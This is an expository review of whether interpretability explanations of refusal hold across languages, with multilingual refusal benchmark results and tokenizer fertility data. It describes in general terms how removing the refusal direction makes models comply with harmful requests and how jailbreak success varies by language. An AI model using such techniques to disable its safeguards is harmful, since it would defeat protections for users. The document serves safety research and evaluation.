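# Whether Explanations of Safety-Relevant Model Behavior Hold Across Languages

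## What an explanation is, and how languages differ

Interpretability research tries to explain why a language model gives a particular output by working out which parts of the input and the network the output depended on. Some of this work concerns safety, such as why a model refuses to help with a crime and why it sometimes fails to refuse. Most of it began with English text. One common form of explanation is a direction in the model's internal activity. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) points out that researchers almost always extract these directions from English prompts and then assume that they apply to other languages.

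Suppose a developer runs a few hundred English prompts through a model, half of them harmful. On the harmful ones, the model's internal activity shifts in a consistent direction, and cancelling the shift makes the model stop refusing. This looks like an explanation of refusal. The developer might then want to rely on it for people who write in Turkish or Yoruba, for example by raising an alarm whenever the shift appears. Turkish verbs usually come at the end of the sentence, and their endings express what takes several words in English. Yoruba, a West African language with about 50 million speakers, has almost no such endings, but developers have far less Yoruba text to train on. The English finding might hold despite the difference in grammar but not the difference in training text, or the reverse.

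### Inside the model

A model works on tokens. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these units, and a token may be a word, part of a word or a few bytes. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that may be hundreds long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. Its attention heads copy information from earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, and its feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their result to the vector that was already there:

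$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \text{attention}(x) + \text{feedforward}\big(x + \text{attention}(x)\big)$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. It does no computing of its own, but every layer reads from it and writes to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token. The numbers computed between input and output are the model's activations. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can measure one component's contribution, subtract it or add something new, and see how the output changes.

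### Word scores, directions and circuits

One kind of explanation gives each input token a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to the output. The direct way to get the score is to delete the token and measure how far the probability of the output falls. A method that takes less compute uses the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the token's vector. Multiplying the gradient by the vector estimates the effect of deleting the token. For a refused request, the explanation might be that the word "poison" accounts for most of the refusal. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) builds on an older distinction between plausibility, which is whether an explanation convinces people, and faithfulness, which is whether it reflects what the model actually used. The "poison" explanation is plausible because people expect that word to matter, but it would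 be unfaithful if the model had actually reacted to "how do I".

Other explanations concern the model's activations rather than its input. A researcher finds a direction by collecting activations on two sets of prompts, averaging each set and subtracting one average from the other. If one set is harmful and the other harmless, the difference is the refusal direction. The claim is that the position of a prompt's activations along this direction predicts whether the model will refuse, and that moving the activations along it changes whether the model refuses. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, and ablation removes the part of the activations that lies along it.

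A direction of this sort answers a question that the researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such question. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i v_i$$

where $b$ is a constant and most of the weights $f_i$ are zero. Each dictionary entry $v_i$ is a feature. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of these methods, put the usual dictionary at 16 to 128 times the length of the activation vector. Features arrive without names. A person or another language model looks at passages where a feature is active and writes a label, such as "plural nouns". When Yoo and colleagues looked up features in this way, the labels came from GPT-5-mini, which wrote them from examples in a mostly English collection of text. A label of that kind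 is a description of what the feature does in English.

A circuit is a more ambitious explanation, which consists of a set of components and the connections through which they produce a behavior. Researchers look for circuits with activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a singular or plural subject, save the activations from one run, and copy a single component's activation into the other. If the output moves toward that of the run it was copied from, the component carried the difference. Zhang and colleagues rate patching and circuit discovery as strong causal evidence and gradients as moderate, but they warn that a circuit depends on the pair of prompts used to find it. This complicates comparisons across languages, because a contrast that changes one token in English may change three in Turkish and none in Chinese.

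Two numbers recur in comparisons between languages. Cosine similarity compares directions, and Jaccard overlap compares sets, such as the features that matter most in each language:

- Cosine: (3, 4) and (4, 3) give (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) give 0.
- Jaccard: {2, 7, 9, 14} and {7, 9, 20, 31} have two members in common out of six in total, which gives 0.33.

Cosine similarity and Jaccard overlap both need a reference point to be interpreted. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.4 is well above chance, though far below the 0.969 that Yoo and colleagues got by extracting the same English direction twice. Jaccard overlap is stricter than it looks, because two sets of 32 features must have about 21 in common to reach 0.5. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations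 of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, report overlaps of up to 50% among the 32 features that mattered most for a grammatical concept in different languages, which is substantial. They measured each feature's importance by its effect on small classifiers trained to detect the concept from the activations, then confirmed with translation tasks that the features could change the model's own output.

### Four ways a language can differ from English

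Typology is the study of languages by structure. One of its main subjects is inflection, which changes the form of a word to mark things like person, number and tense.

| Language | "I go" or "I am going" | "She goes" or "she is going" |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | wǒ qù (I go) | tā qù (she go) |
| English | I go | she go-es |
| Turkish | gid-iyor-um (go + present + I) | gid-iyor (go + present) |

Chinese verbs don't change with the subject, while English verbs change in the third person singular. In Turkish, the ending *-um* alone identifies the speaker, so the sentence needs no pronoun. Turkish is an agglutinative language, which strings together word parts (morphemes) that each tend to carry one piece of grammar. For example, *ev-ler-den* (house + plural + from) means "from the houses". A fusional language such as Spanish packs several pieces into one ending, so the *-o* of *hablo* ("I speak")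 marks person, number and tense together. In Chinese and Yoruba, by contrast, most words consist of a single morpheme.

Languages also differ in which categories they mark. Brinkmann and colleagues found one feature that ranked among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 of their languages that inflect for it. They left gender out of their Turkish tests because Turkish has none, so this omission does not show that the feature fails in Turkish. Refusal differs from gender because people can make a harmful request in any language. Grammar can affect an explanation of refusal only indirectly, through where the information appears in the sentence and how the tokenizer splits it.

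Word order decides where it sits. English puts the verb in the middle and Turkish puts it last:

- English: *The student read the book.*
- Turkish: *Öğrenci kitab-ı oku-du.* (student, book + object, read + past)

In these models, attention at each token covers only that token and earlier ones. When a model reaches the word for "book" in the English sentence, it has already read the verb, but in Turkish the verb comes later. An explanation that depends on a fixed position in the sentence therefore may not hold across languages. Word order is less of a problem for an explanation that uses activations from the end of the prompt, as the usual method for finding the refusal direction does, because the model has read the whole prompt by then.

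Script matters because the tokenizer works on written symbols. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and the same word becomes different tokens in each, though its grammar and meaning stay the same. Scripts also differ in bytes per character. In UTF-8, the standard text encoding, a basic Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and a Thai letter three.

Tokenization turns these differences into different inputs. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary from character sequences that are frequent in their training text, so common English words stay whole, while Turkish words are often split. *Mecellem Models* (2026) explains that a tokenizer designed for Turkish grammar would cut *çalışıyorlar*, "they are working", into *çalış*, *ıyor* and *lar*, for the root, the present tense and the plural, whereas tokenizers trained on English often cut at arbitrary points. The position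 of the cuts matters as well as their number. In *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) argue that missing a boundary between two suffixes can do more damage than missing one between stem and suffix. Suffixes are short, and one that loses half its letters to a neighboring token may no longer be recognizable.

Fertility is the average number of tokens a tokenizer uses per word of a language. A ten-word sentence that becomes 23 tokens has a fertility of 2.3. *The African Language Tax* (2026) measured a fertility of 1.22 for English and a median of 2.29 for African languages with one common tokenizer. The measure assumes spaces between words, so Yoo and colleagues had to count tokens per character for Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese.

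High fertility hinders each kind of explanation differently. It splits a word's score among fragments. A direction computed by averaging over all tokens may be weaker when many of the tokens mean little by themselves. In circuit studies, high fertility reduces the number of usable test cases. For inflecting languages, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, could use only verbs whose two forms differed in the last token alone.

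Researchers who want to choose languages by structure rather than availability can use a typological database. Grambank records 195 grammatical features for 2,467 language varieties, according to *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (2024). Most entries are yes, no or unknown. *The Past, Present, and Future of Typological Databases in NLP* (2023) points out that Grambank lists the word orders that are possible in a language, while the older World Atlas of Language Structures gives the dominant one. Even *URIEL+* (2024), a larger collection that includes Grambank's features, does not cover script, so two languages can look similar in such a database without sharing any letters.

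### What it means for an explanation to hold

"The explanation holds in Turkish" can mean at least four things.

| Meaning | What a researcher checks |
|---|---|
| The same components are involved | Do the same heads, features or directions matter in both languages? |
| Changing them has the same effect | Does adding or removing them alter the output in the same way? |
| The label still describes them | Do they respond to the same thing in the new language? |
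| The explanation accounts for failures | Does it predict when the model goes wrong, as well as when it goes right? |

Changing a direction can have the same effect in another language even when the direction's label fits less well there. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the English refusal direction made models comply with more harmful requests in every language tested, including Yoruba. But outside English, the same models often failed to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the label "harmful" fitted much less well. A developer who had tested only removal would conclude that the direction works in Yoruba, and could then build an alarm on it that misses harmful Yoruba requests.

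A component can also matter in a language where its English label does not fit. Gidi and colleagues looked for attention heads that help a model match a verb to its subject, and their broader measure picks out heads even in Chinese, where verbs do not mark agreement. They interpret these heads as helping to predict the right word in context, and do not claim that the heads always encode an inflection. The study also discarded every prompt on which the model produced the wrong verb form, which is a sensible way to find the mechanism behind correct answers but leaves the wrong answers unexplained. For safety, this is the most serious gap of the four, because we need to explain why a model complied with a request it should have refused.

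The Assistant Axis, which Yoo and colleagues studied, shows how far the meanings can diverge within one study. The axis is the difference between a model's average activation when it answers in its default persona and its average when it plays a character. An earlier team had defined it in English. Yoo and colleagues extracted it again in 31 languages from Qwen3-32B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, using translations of the same 30 roles and 50 questions. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise is unlikely to explain the Swahili figure, since two separate Swahili extractions agreed at 0.886.

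The label nonetheless fit fairly well across languages. A method that identifies which words a direction makes the model more likely to produce ranked "recommendations" or "policies" first in 26 of the 31 languages. In nine languages, on harmful requests combined with a role-playing instruction, steering the model strongly toward the assistant end cut the rate of clearly harmful help from 51% to 23%. The English axis did about as well as each language's own. With weaker steering, or steering away from the assistant end, a language's own axis had slightly more effect.

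The calibration did not carry over to other languages. One proposed safeguard sets a floor along the axis and raises any activation that falls below it. With a floor set on English data, the model's ordinary state lies above the floor in English but below it in all 30 other languages. The safeguard would therefore intervene in an innocent Swahili conversation that it would leave alone in English.

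### Structure or scarcity

When an English explanation fails in another language, the obvious possible cause is that language's grammar or script, but the cause may instead be a lack of training data. Languages unlike English in structure are often also low-resource, meaning that little text and few tools exist for training models on them, however many people speak them. A model that has seen little Swahili may have learned it badly, and the explanation may fail for that reason alone.

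Yoo and colleagues tried to separate the effects of scarce data and distance from English. They measured resources by each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and distance by comparing lists of basic vocabulary. Both measures correlated with how closely a language's axis matched the English one, but only web share remained significant when both were in a single regression. That favors scarcity, although vocabulary lists don't capture differences in word order or inflection. When fertility and web share were used to predict similarity to the English axis, both remained significant. But fertility can't distinguish between the two explanations, because it rises both when a language has long inflected words and when the tokenizer has seen little of the language. Neither explanation accounts for Chinese, which has one of the largest web shares in the set but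 a cosine of only 0.621.

A cleaner design holds grammatical structure fixed and varies the amount of data. Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, is agglutinative like Turkish but has much less text. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) found that fertility differed between models by a factor of 2.67 in Bashkir but only 1.25 in Turkish, and attributed the larger gap to the scarcity of text. The paper rules out script because every model's vocabulary contains Cyrillic. However, Bashkir uses several letters that Russian lacks, so script may still play some part.

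The same dispute appears in research on how well models learn languages at all. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) reanalyzed older results for 50 languages and found that models predicted agglutinative languages worse than fusional ones even after controlling for the number of training tokens. When they compared models whose training data had been scaled to account for how many bytes each language needs, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077), so they concluded that the amount of data explained it. Poelman and colleagues reject this inference. They argue that the prediction scores aren't comparable because they came from models with different tokenizers and test texts, and that sorting languages into two broad groups hides large differences within each. A p-value of 0.077 is in any case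 weak evidence that no gap exists.

Turkish and Yoruba would make a useful test because they differ from English in nearly opposite ways. Turkish grammar is far from English, but a moderate amount of Turkish text is available. Yoruba is closer to English, with the verb between subject and object, little inflection and a Latin alphabet with added marks, but Yoruba text is scarce. Wang and colleagues tabulated refusals for three models, and all three complied with more than half of the harmful requests in Yoruba, which grammar alone would hardly predict. Their 14 languages did not include Turkish.

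## How often models refuse harmful requests in different languages

The Yoruba figures come from PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless English prompts that Wang and colleagues translated into 13 other languages with Google Translate. For a baseline, they gave 572 harmful prompts per language to three small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They translated the answers back into English and used a classifier, WildGuard, to label each one as refusal or compliance. A model's compliance rate is the share of requests it did not refuse.

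| Language | Family | Script | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Germanic | Latin | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| French | Romance | Latin | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Spanish | Romance | Latin | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Italian | Romance | Latin | 2.6% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Dutch | Germanic | Latin | 3.0% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| German | Germanic | Latin | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
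| Russian | Slavic | Cyrillic | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | Semitic | Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Polish | Slavic | Latin | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Thai | Tai-Kadai | Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Chinese | Sinitic | Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | Japonic | Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | Koreanic | Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | Niger-Congo | Latin | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

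Small differences near the top of the table mean little. Llama complied with 11 prompts in English (1.9%) and 17 in Dutch (3.0%). Script doesn't explain the large differences, since Yoruba uses Latin letters and has the worst result for all three models. Llama also complied more often in Polish, which uses Latin letters too, than in Russian or Arabic. Language family doesn't explain them either. Llama's rate in Polish is more than twice its rate in Russian, though both languages are Slavic, and Qwen complied more often in Dutch, a close relative of English, than in Chinese.

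Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned for a given model if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Yoruba clearly fails that standard. Korean and Japanese are harder to classify. They have the second- and third-lowest refusal rates for every model, although there is no shortage of text in either language. Linguists have not established that the two are related, and their scripts differ. But both are agglutinative and put the verb at the end, and no other language in the set has both traits. This is the best hint in PolyRefuse that a language's structure affects refusal, though it rests on two languages.

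### European and West African languages

A comparison of European languages points toward scarce data instead. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduced RefusEU, a dataset in 12 European languages. Its test has 1,400 prompts per language, spread evenly over 14 kinds of harm. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the prompts in English, 2.3% in Polish, 13.0% in Czech, 33.7% in Slovenian and 34.6% in Latvian. These rates are not comparable with those from PolyRefuse, because language models wrote the RefusEU prompts separately in each language and many were written to get around a refusal.

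Polish, Czech and Slovenian are all Slavic languages with rich inflection and a Latin alphabet, so grammar and script can hardly explain a fifteenfold difference between Polish and Slovenian. Slovenian has only about two million speakers and far less text than Polish. With the 70-billion-parameter version of the same model, the Slovenian rate fell to 7.4% and the Latvian rate to 5.6%, as one would expect if the smaller model had learned these languages less well. Krasnodębska and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis by Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, who found that attacks on GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 tended to succeed more often in the less-resourced official languages of the EU.

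RefusEU also includes training data, which allowed a test of whether safety training in English is enough. Krasnodębska and colleagues started from versions of Llama whose refusals other developers had already removed. They then trained these models on pairs of answers to harmful prompts, one a refusal and the other harmful, so that the refusal became more likely. The runs differed in the languages of the pairs. These are the average rates of harmful answers across all 12 languages:

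| Training data | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 59.4% | 67.9% |
| English only | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Eleven languages without English | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| All twelve languages equally | 3.5% | 0.5% |

After training in English alone, the 70B model's rate was 0.05% in English but 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training doesn't ensure safety in other languages. They also describe the twelve-language mix as the best for both model sizes, but their results support this only at 70B. At 8B, the mix had the highest average rate of the four.

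The twelve-language run also used more training data than the English-only run (34,668 pairs compared with 2,889), which could partly explain its advantage at 70B. Additional 8B runs, each trained on a single language, give a fairer comparison. Training on English transferred best to other languages, with harmful answers to no more than 6.2% of prompts in any language. The model trained only on Latvian still gave harmful answers to 35% of English prompts.

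Some of that carry-over may come from the model switching to English. After English-only training, the 8B model answered in the user's language much less often, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. OpenAI's released open-weight model gpt-oss-20b also switches to English. Its rate of harmful answers stayed at or below 2% in every language, but it almost always refused with the same stock English sentence, whatever the language of the request. This keeps the harmful answer from the user, but a low rate in Latvian is no evidence that the model can write a refusal in Latvian.

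The model's earlier safety training also matters. Removing a model's refusals may leave intact what it had learned about which requests are harmful, in English or in Slovak. A little English training could then have reconnected a mechanism that already covered several languages. A model that had never had safety training might need much more training.

There is less evidence for West African languages. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 on 14 harmful requests in each of four Nigerian languages. The model refused about 90% of the matching English requests, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers. Faruna wrote the requests directly in each language, so machine translation can't explain the lower refusal rates.

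To express the loss as one number, Faruna defines "Refusal Centroid Drift" for a language $L$ as

$$\text{RCD}(L) = 1 - \frac{R_L}{R_{\text{EN}}}$$

where $R_L$ and $R_{\text{EN}}$ are the refusal rates in that language and in English. For Igala this gives 1 − 0.35/0.90 = 0.61. The published value is 0.55, which is just the difference between the two rates, and the other three languages show the same slip. The name is also misleading. It suggests that the center of a cluster of activations has moved, but Faruna measured no activations, and acknowledges this.

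With 14 requests per language, a single answer changes the refusal rate by seven percentage points. Yoruba and Igala are only about three answers apart, so their order could easily be due to chance. A more serious problem is that the English requests were blunt, while the others were given a cultural or historical setting. Faruna reports that language mattered more than framing, but gives no separate English figures for framed requests. The grading program also looked for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it would have counted many refusals written in Hausa as compliance. Models probably do refuse less often in these languages than in English, since PolyRefuse found a drop in Yoruba using quite different methods, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

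### Frontier models

Leading laboratories publish little that would allow the same comparison for their newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, covers single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them without developer instructions, and to 99.53% with the instructions it has on claude.ai. It refused almost no harmless requests in the same languages, so indiscriminate refusal does not explain these figures.

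Both percentages combine results from all seven languages. If each language had an equal share of the prompts and all the failures were in one language, that language's failure rate would be 37% without instructions and at most 3.3% on the website. Such a concentration is unlikely. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, mentions only minimal differences between the same languages, and Anthropic attributes most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against another recent model to questions about illegal drugs. But none of the seven is as low-resource as Yoruba or Igala. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives its results on safe answers and jailbreak resistance by type of harm, not by language.

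In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, outside researchers Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to judge whether prompts in 17 languages were harmful. They scored the judgments with F1, which is 1 for perfect judgments and falls with both missed harms and false alarms. GPT-5.2 scored 0.88 in English and between 0.84 and 0.87 in the other 16 languages. Turkish appeared only in a second benchmark, based on regional rules about AI, where GPT-5.2 scored 0.87 against 0.89 in English.

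Judging a request is a different task from refusing it. In the same report, Ma and colleagues present an extreme case in which Grok 4.1 Fast, under one jailbreak attack, gave safe answers 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese. Yet when asked to judge prompts, Grok scored 0.82 in Chinese, close to its 0.87 in English. The jailbreak result doesn't measure how often Grok refuses ordinary Chinese requests.

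Government testers have produced the most careful grading, though on older models. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe a joint exercise in which AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and several other countries tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages and had people read the answers. The results are older than the publication date suggests, since the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had already announced the exercise in February 2025, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

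On average, reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English, a far smaller gap than the one for Yoruba in PolyRefuse. On requests for private information, English scored below the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. The largest weaknesses were on jailbreak prompts, where at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili.

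For widely used languages, the gap in refusal rates on plain requests seems to have become small in at least some frontier models by 2026, though attacks can still make it large. For languages like Yoruba, the available evidence is limited to Faruna's 14 requests to a model for which Google had already released a successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

### What the percentages can hide

A compliance rate depends on a chain of steps, and an error at any of them can look like a failure to refuse.

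Translation can change a request. Google Translate may turn a clear English threat into something vague in Yoruba, and answering the vague version is not a safety failure. Wang and colleagues checked for this by translating the prompts back and comparing them with the originals. This method catches lost meaning but not unnatural phrasing, which may also make a prompt unlike anything in the model's safety training. Even an exact translation may not be harmful in another country. For example, the Canadian team in the joint exercise had a prompt meant to test copyright violation with T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

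The answer is then translated too, so WildGuard was given only an English version of the Korean or Yoruba text. Translation may make a hesitant or indirect refusal read like an ordinary reply. Vij and colleagues report that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to avoid a flat no, which would be impolite. This may partly explain why Korean and Japanese look so bad in PolyRefuse, but French refusals were indirect too, and Llama's French compliance rate was 2.3%. Graders in the joint exercise, who read the answers untranslated, also found weak spots in Japanese and Korean.

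Incoherent answers complicate grading mainly in low-resource languages. In one example from the joint exercise, a model was asked in Telugu whether a certain man was someone's father and replied with a garbled story about a film star, partly in English. The reply was neither a refusal nor usable. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for such cases. A grader that has to choose between refusal and compliance will probably pick compliance, so Llama's 82.9% in Yoruba measures how often the model failed to refuse, not how often it gave usable help. RefusEU is less exposed to this problem because its graders looked for harmful content. However, the graders were language models, and two of them had also selected the prompts, so the test would omit any kind of harm that both overlook.

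Automated graders can also err in the models' favor. In the joint exercise, the grading model's ratings differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common reason was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway, which the grading model often rated as acceptable. No simple correction would make every non-English figure more accurate, because garbled Yoruba makes a model look worse than it is and a disclaimer in Japanese can make it look better.

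### Five possible explanations

None of these problems is likely to explain all of a difference as large as 2% versus 83%. Something inside the model must differ between the languages, and it could differ in several places. In the table, a model "registers" harm if its activations differ systematically between harmful and harmless requests, whether or not it refuses. Yoruba represents any language with a high compliance rate.

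| Possible explanation | What researchers should find in the activations |
|---|---|
| The model does not understand the request | Activations for a Yoruba prompt have little in common with those for its English version, and no classifier can tell harmful Yoruba prompts from harmless ones |
| It understands the request but does not register harm | The activations reflect what the request is about, but harmful prompts lie among the harmless ones |
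| It registers harm along a direction that refusal does not read | A classifier trained on Yoruba prompts separates the two groups, but their positions along the refusal direction overlap |
| It registers harm but does not produce a refusal | Harmful prompts lie as far along the refusal direction as in English, but the answer does not begin as a refusal |
| Splitting into many tokens weakens the signal | Harmful prompts shift in the right direction but not as far, and the shift shrinks as the number of tokens grows |

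Poor understanding is the easiest of these explanations to check without looking inside the model, because it should also worsen answers to harmless requests. If Llama can't explain in Yoruba how to cook rice, its failure to refuse a request about poison doesn't need a separate explanation specific to safety. Using requests written directly in the language doesn't rule out poor understanding, although Faruna argues that it does. It ensures that a Yoruba speaker would understand the request, but the model still might not.

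The judging scores from Ma and colleagues weaken the argument that frontier models can't recognize harm in major languages. Grok evidently could in Chinese, at least when asked to look for it. But a model may not make the same assessment unprompted while answering a request, or an attack may disguise the harm. Researchers would have to examine the model's activations during an ordinary answer to distinguish these two possibilities.

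Wang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model could represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. Safety training might have linked the two only for the kinds of activations that English prompts produce. Or the link might work, but the model might give the opening words of a Yoruba refusal a low probability because refusals in Yoruba were rare in its training data. In that case, it could still refuse in English, as gpt-oss-20b does. Steering should help distinguish these possibilities. If pushing the activations along the refusal direction makes the model refuse in Yoruba, it is able to produce a refusal, and the failure happens at an earlier step.

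The token explanation is the hardest to test separately, because languages with high fertility (many tokens per word) usually also have little training text. Researchers could compare prompts in one language that have the same meaning but different token counts, or write the same sentences in two scripts. Splitting words into more tokens may not matter much by itself, because attention can recombine the fragments by the end of the prompt, where researchers usually measure the refusal direction. If the model recombines them badly, the result is hard to distinguish from poor understanding.

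The explanation may also differ by language. A model may comply with most harmful requests in Yoruba because it understands little Yoruba, and with a quarter of those in Korean for some other reason, since it presumably understands Korean well enough.

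## Scores for individual words, and how tokenizers split them

Attribution methods score tokens rather than the words people read. If a tokenizer cuts a word into six pieces, the word has six scores, and someone has to decide how to combine them before naming the word that mattered most. This problem rarely arises in English.

### How many tokens the same text takes

There are two ways to measure the difference between languages. One is fertility (tokens per word). The other is to take the same sentence in two languages and divide one token count by the other, so that a ratio of 2 means the translation takes twice as many tokens as the English version. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, computed this ratio for ten tokenizers, using FLORES-200, a set of sentences with human translations into 200 languages. These are the results for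 four of the tokenizers:

| Language | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (2022) | Llama 3 (2024) | GPT-4o (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 3.19 | 1.89 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Vietnamese | 4.60 | 2.47 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Hindi | 7.51 | 4.83 | 2.56 | 1.59 |
| Telugu | 13.18 | 8.44 | 8.44 | 1.96 |
| Shan (Myanmar) | 19.09 | 15.33 | 15.13 | 8.10 |

The ratios for the older tokenizers are consistent with those Petrov and colleagues reported in 2023, which went up to about 15. OpenAI kept GPT-4o's tokenizer for GPT-5, so the last column also applies to GPT-5.

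Other recent tokenizers vary widely. Chaudhary (2026), in *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, measured a ratio of 8.93 for Burmese with the tokenizer of Qwen3, a model from 2025, and 11.62 with Llama 3's. For Nepali, the ratio fell from 4.42 with Qwen3 to 2.20 with its successor, Qwen3.5. Hindi can now come close to English. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) reports a ratio for Hindi of 1.32 with the tokenizer of two models from the Indian company Sarvam, and 1.03 with the largest version of its own tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of about 512,000 entries. Both figures are relative to GPT-4o's count for English.

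Fertility figures need more care, because a word does not carry the same amount of content in every language. For Amharic, an Ethiopian language, Churchill and Skiena found a ratio of 5.91 with GPT-4o's tokenizer. *The African Language Tax* reports 7.36 with the same tokenizer. This is the ratio of tokens per word in Amharic (8.97) to tokens per word in English (1.22), although the paper presents it as the extra tokens needed for the same meaning. Amharic probably needs fewer words than English for the same content, which would explain why 7.36 is higher than 5.91. Google's Gemma 4 brings Amharic down to 3.04 tokens per word.

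For Turkish, *VerChol* (2026) gives about 2.5 tokens per word with Llama 3.1, 2.2 with Gemma 2 and 1.8 with GPT-4o, against about 1.24 for English. It marks the Turkish figures as estimates from earlier work. They also overstate how many more tokens Turkish text needs than English, because Turkish can say the same thing in fewer words. "The student read the book" has five words, and its Turkish translation has three. Fertility can be even more misleading in languages without spaces. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) reports 0.37 for Thai with Gemma 3, which looks better than English because the unit is a single character. Gubler advises comparing tokenizers within a language, not languages with each other.

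In *The African Language Tax*, four tokenizers use 1.85 to 2.55 times as many tokens per word for Yoruba as for English. This increase is moderate, but Yoruba has by far the worst refusal rates in PolyRefuse, so splitting is unlikely to be the main reason for those rates. However, the four tokenizers do not include those of the models that Wang and colleagues tested.

### Why some languages take more

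Most current tokenizers learn their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters or bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in the training text, adds it to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Rare sequences therefore stay split into several tokens. In Churchill and Skiena's example, "she shakes shoes", the first merge joins *s* and *h*, the second joins the preceding space to *sh*, and the third joins *e* and *s*.

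Inflection makes sequences rarer by dividing a word's occurrences among many forms. The English noun *house* has two common forms, *house* and *houses*. A Turkish noun takes plural, possessive and case endings in dozens of combinations, and each one occurs less often than the English word. Hindi and Marathi are related and both use Devanagari, so they can be compared within one script. Many function words are separate words in Hindi, as in English, while in Marathi many are attached to the noun or verb. GPT-4o's tokenizer needs 1.57 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, and 1.82 times as many for Marathi. There is also less Marathi text online, so grammar may not account for the whole difference.

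How a tokenizer splits words also depends on how much of its vocabulary the developer devotes to the language. The multilingual model mmBERT has a vocabulary of 256,000 entries, but Turkish makes up only about 1.3% of its training text. *TabiBERT* (2025) found that mmBERT's tokenizer splits Turkish into 41% more tokens than one built for Turkish. If a script has hardly any entries in the vocabulary, the tokenizer may have to split each character into bytes. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) measured 13.6 tokens per word for Odia, a language of eastern India, with Qwen3's tokenizer and 18.2 with one from Mistral.

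Some of the extra tokens in South Asian scripts have a different cause. Before merging, a tokenizer cuts the text into rough words, and no merge can cross a cut. GPT-2's rule for this step defines a word as an unbroken run of letters, and many later models inherited it. In Devanagari, most vowels are written as signs attached to a consonant, and the Unicode standard does not class those signs as letters. The rule therefore cuts a word at every vowel sign and splits *nepālī*, the name of the Nepali language, into six pieces.

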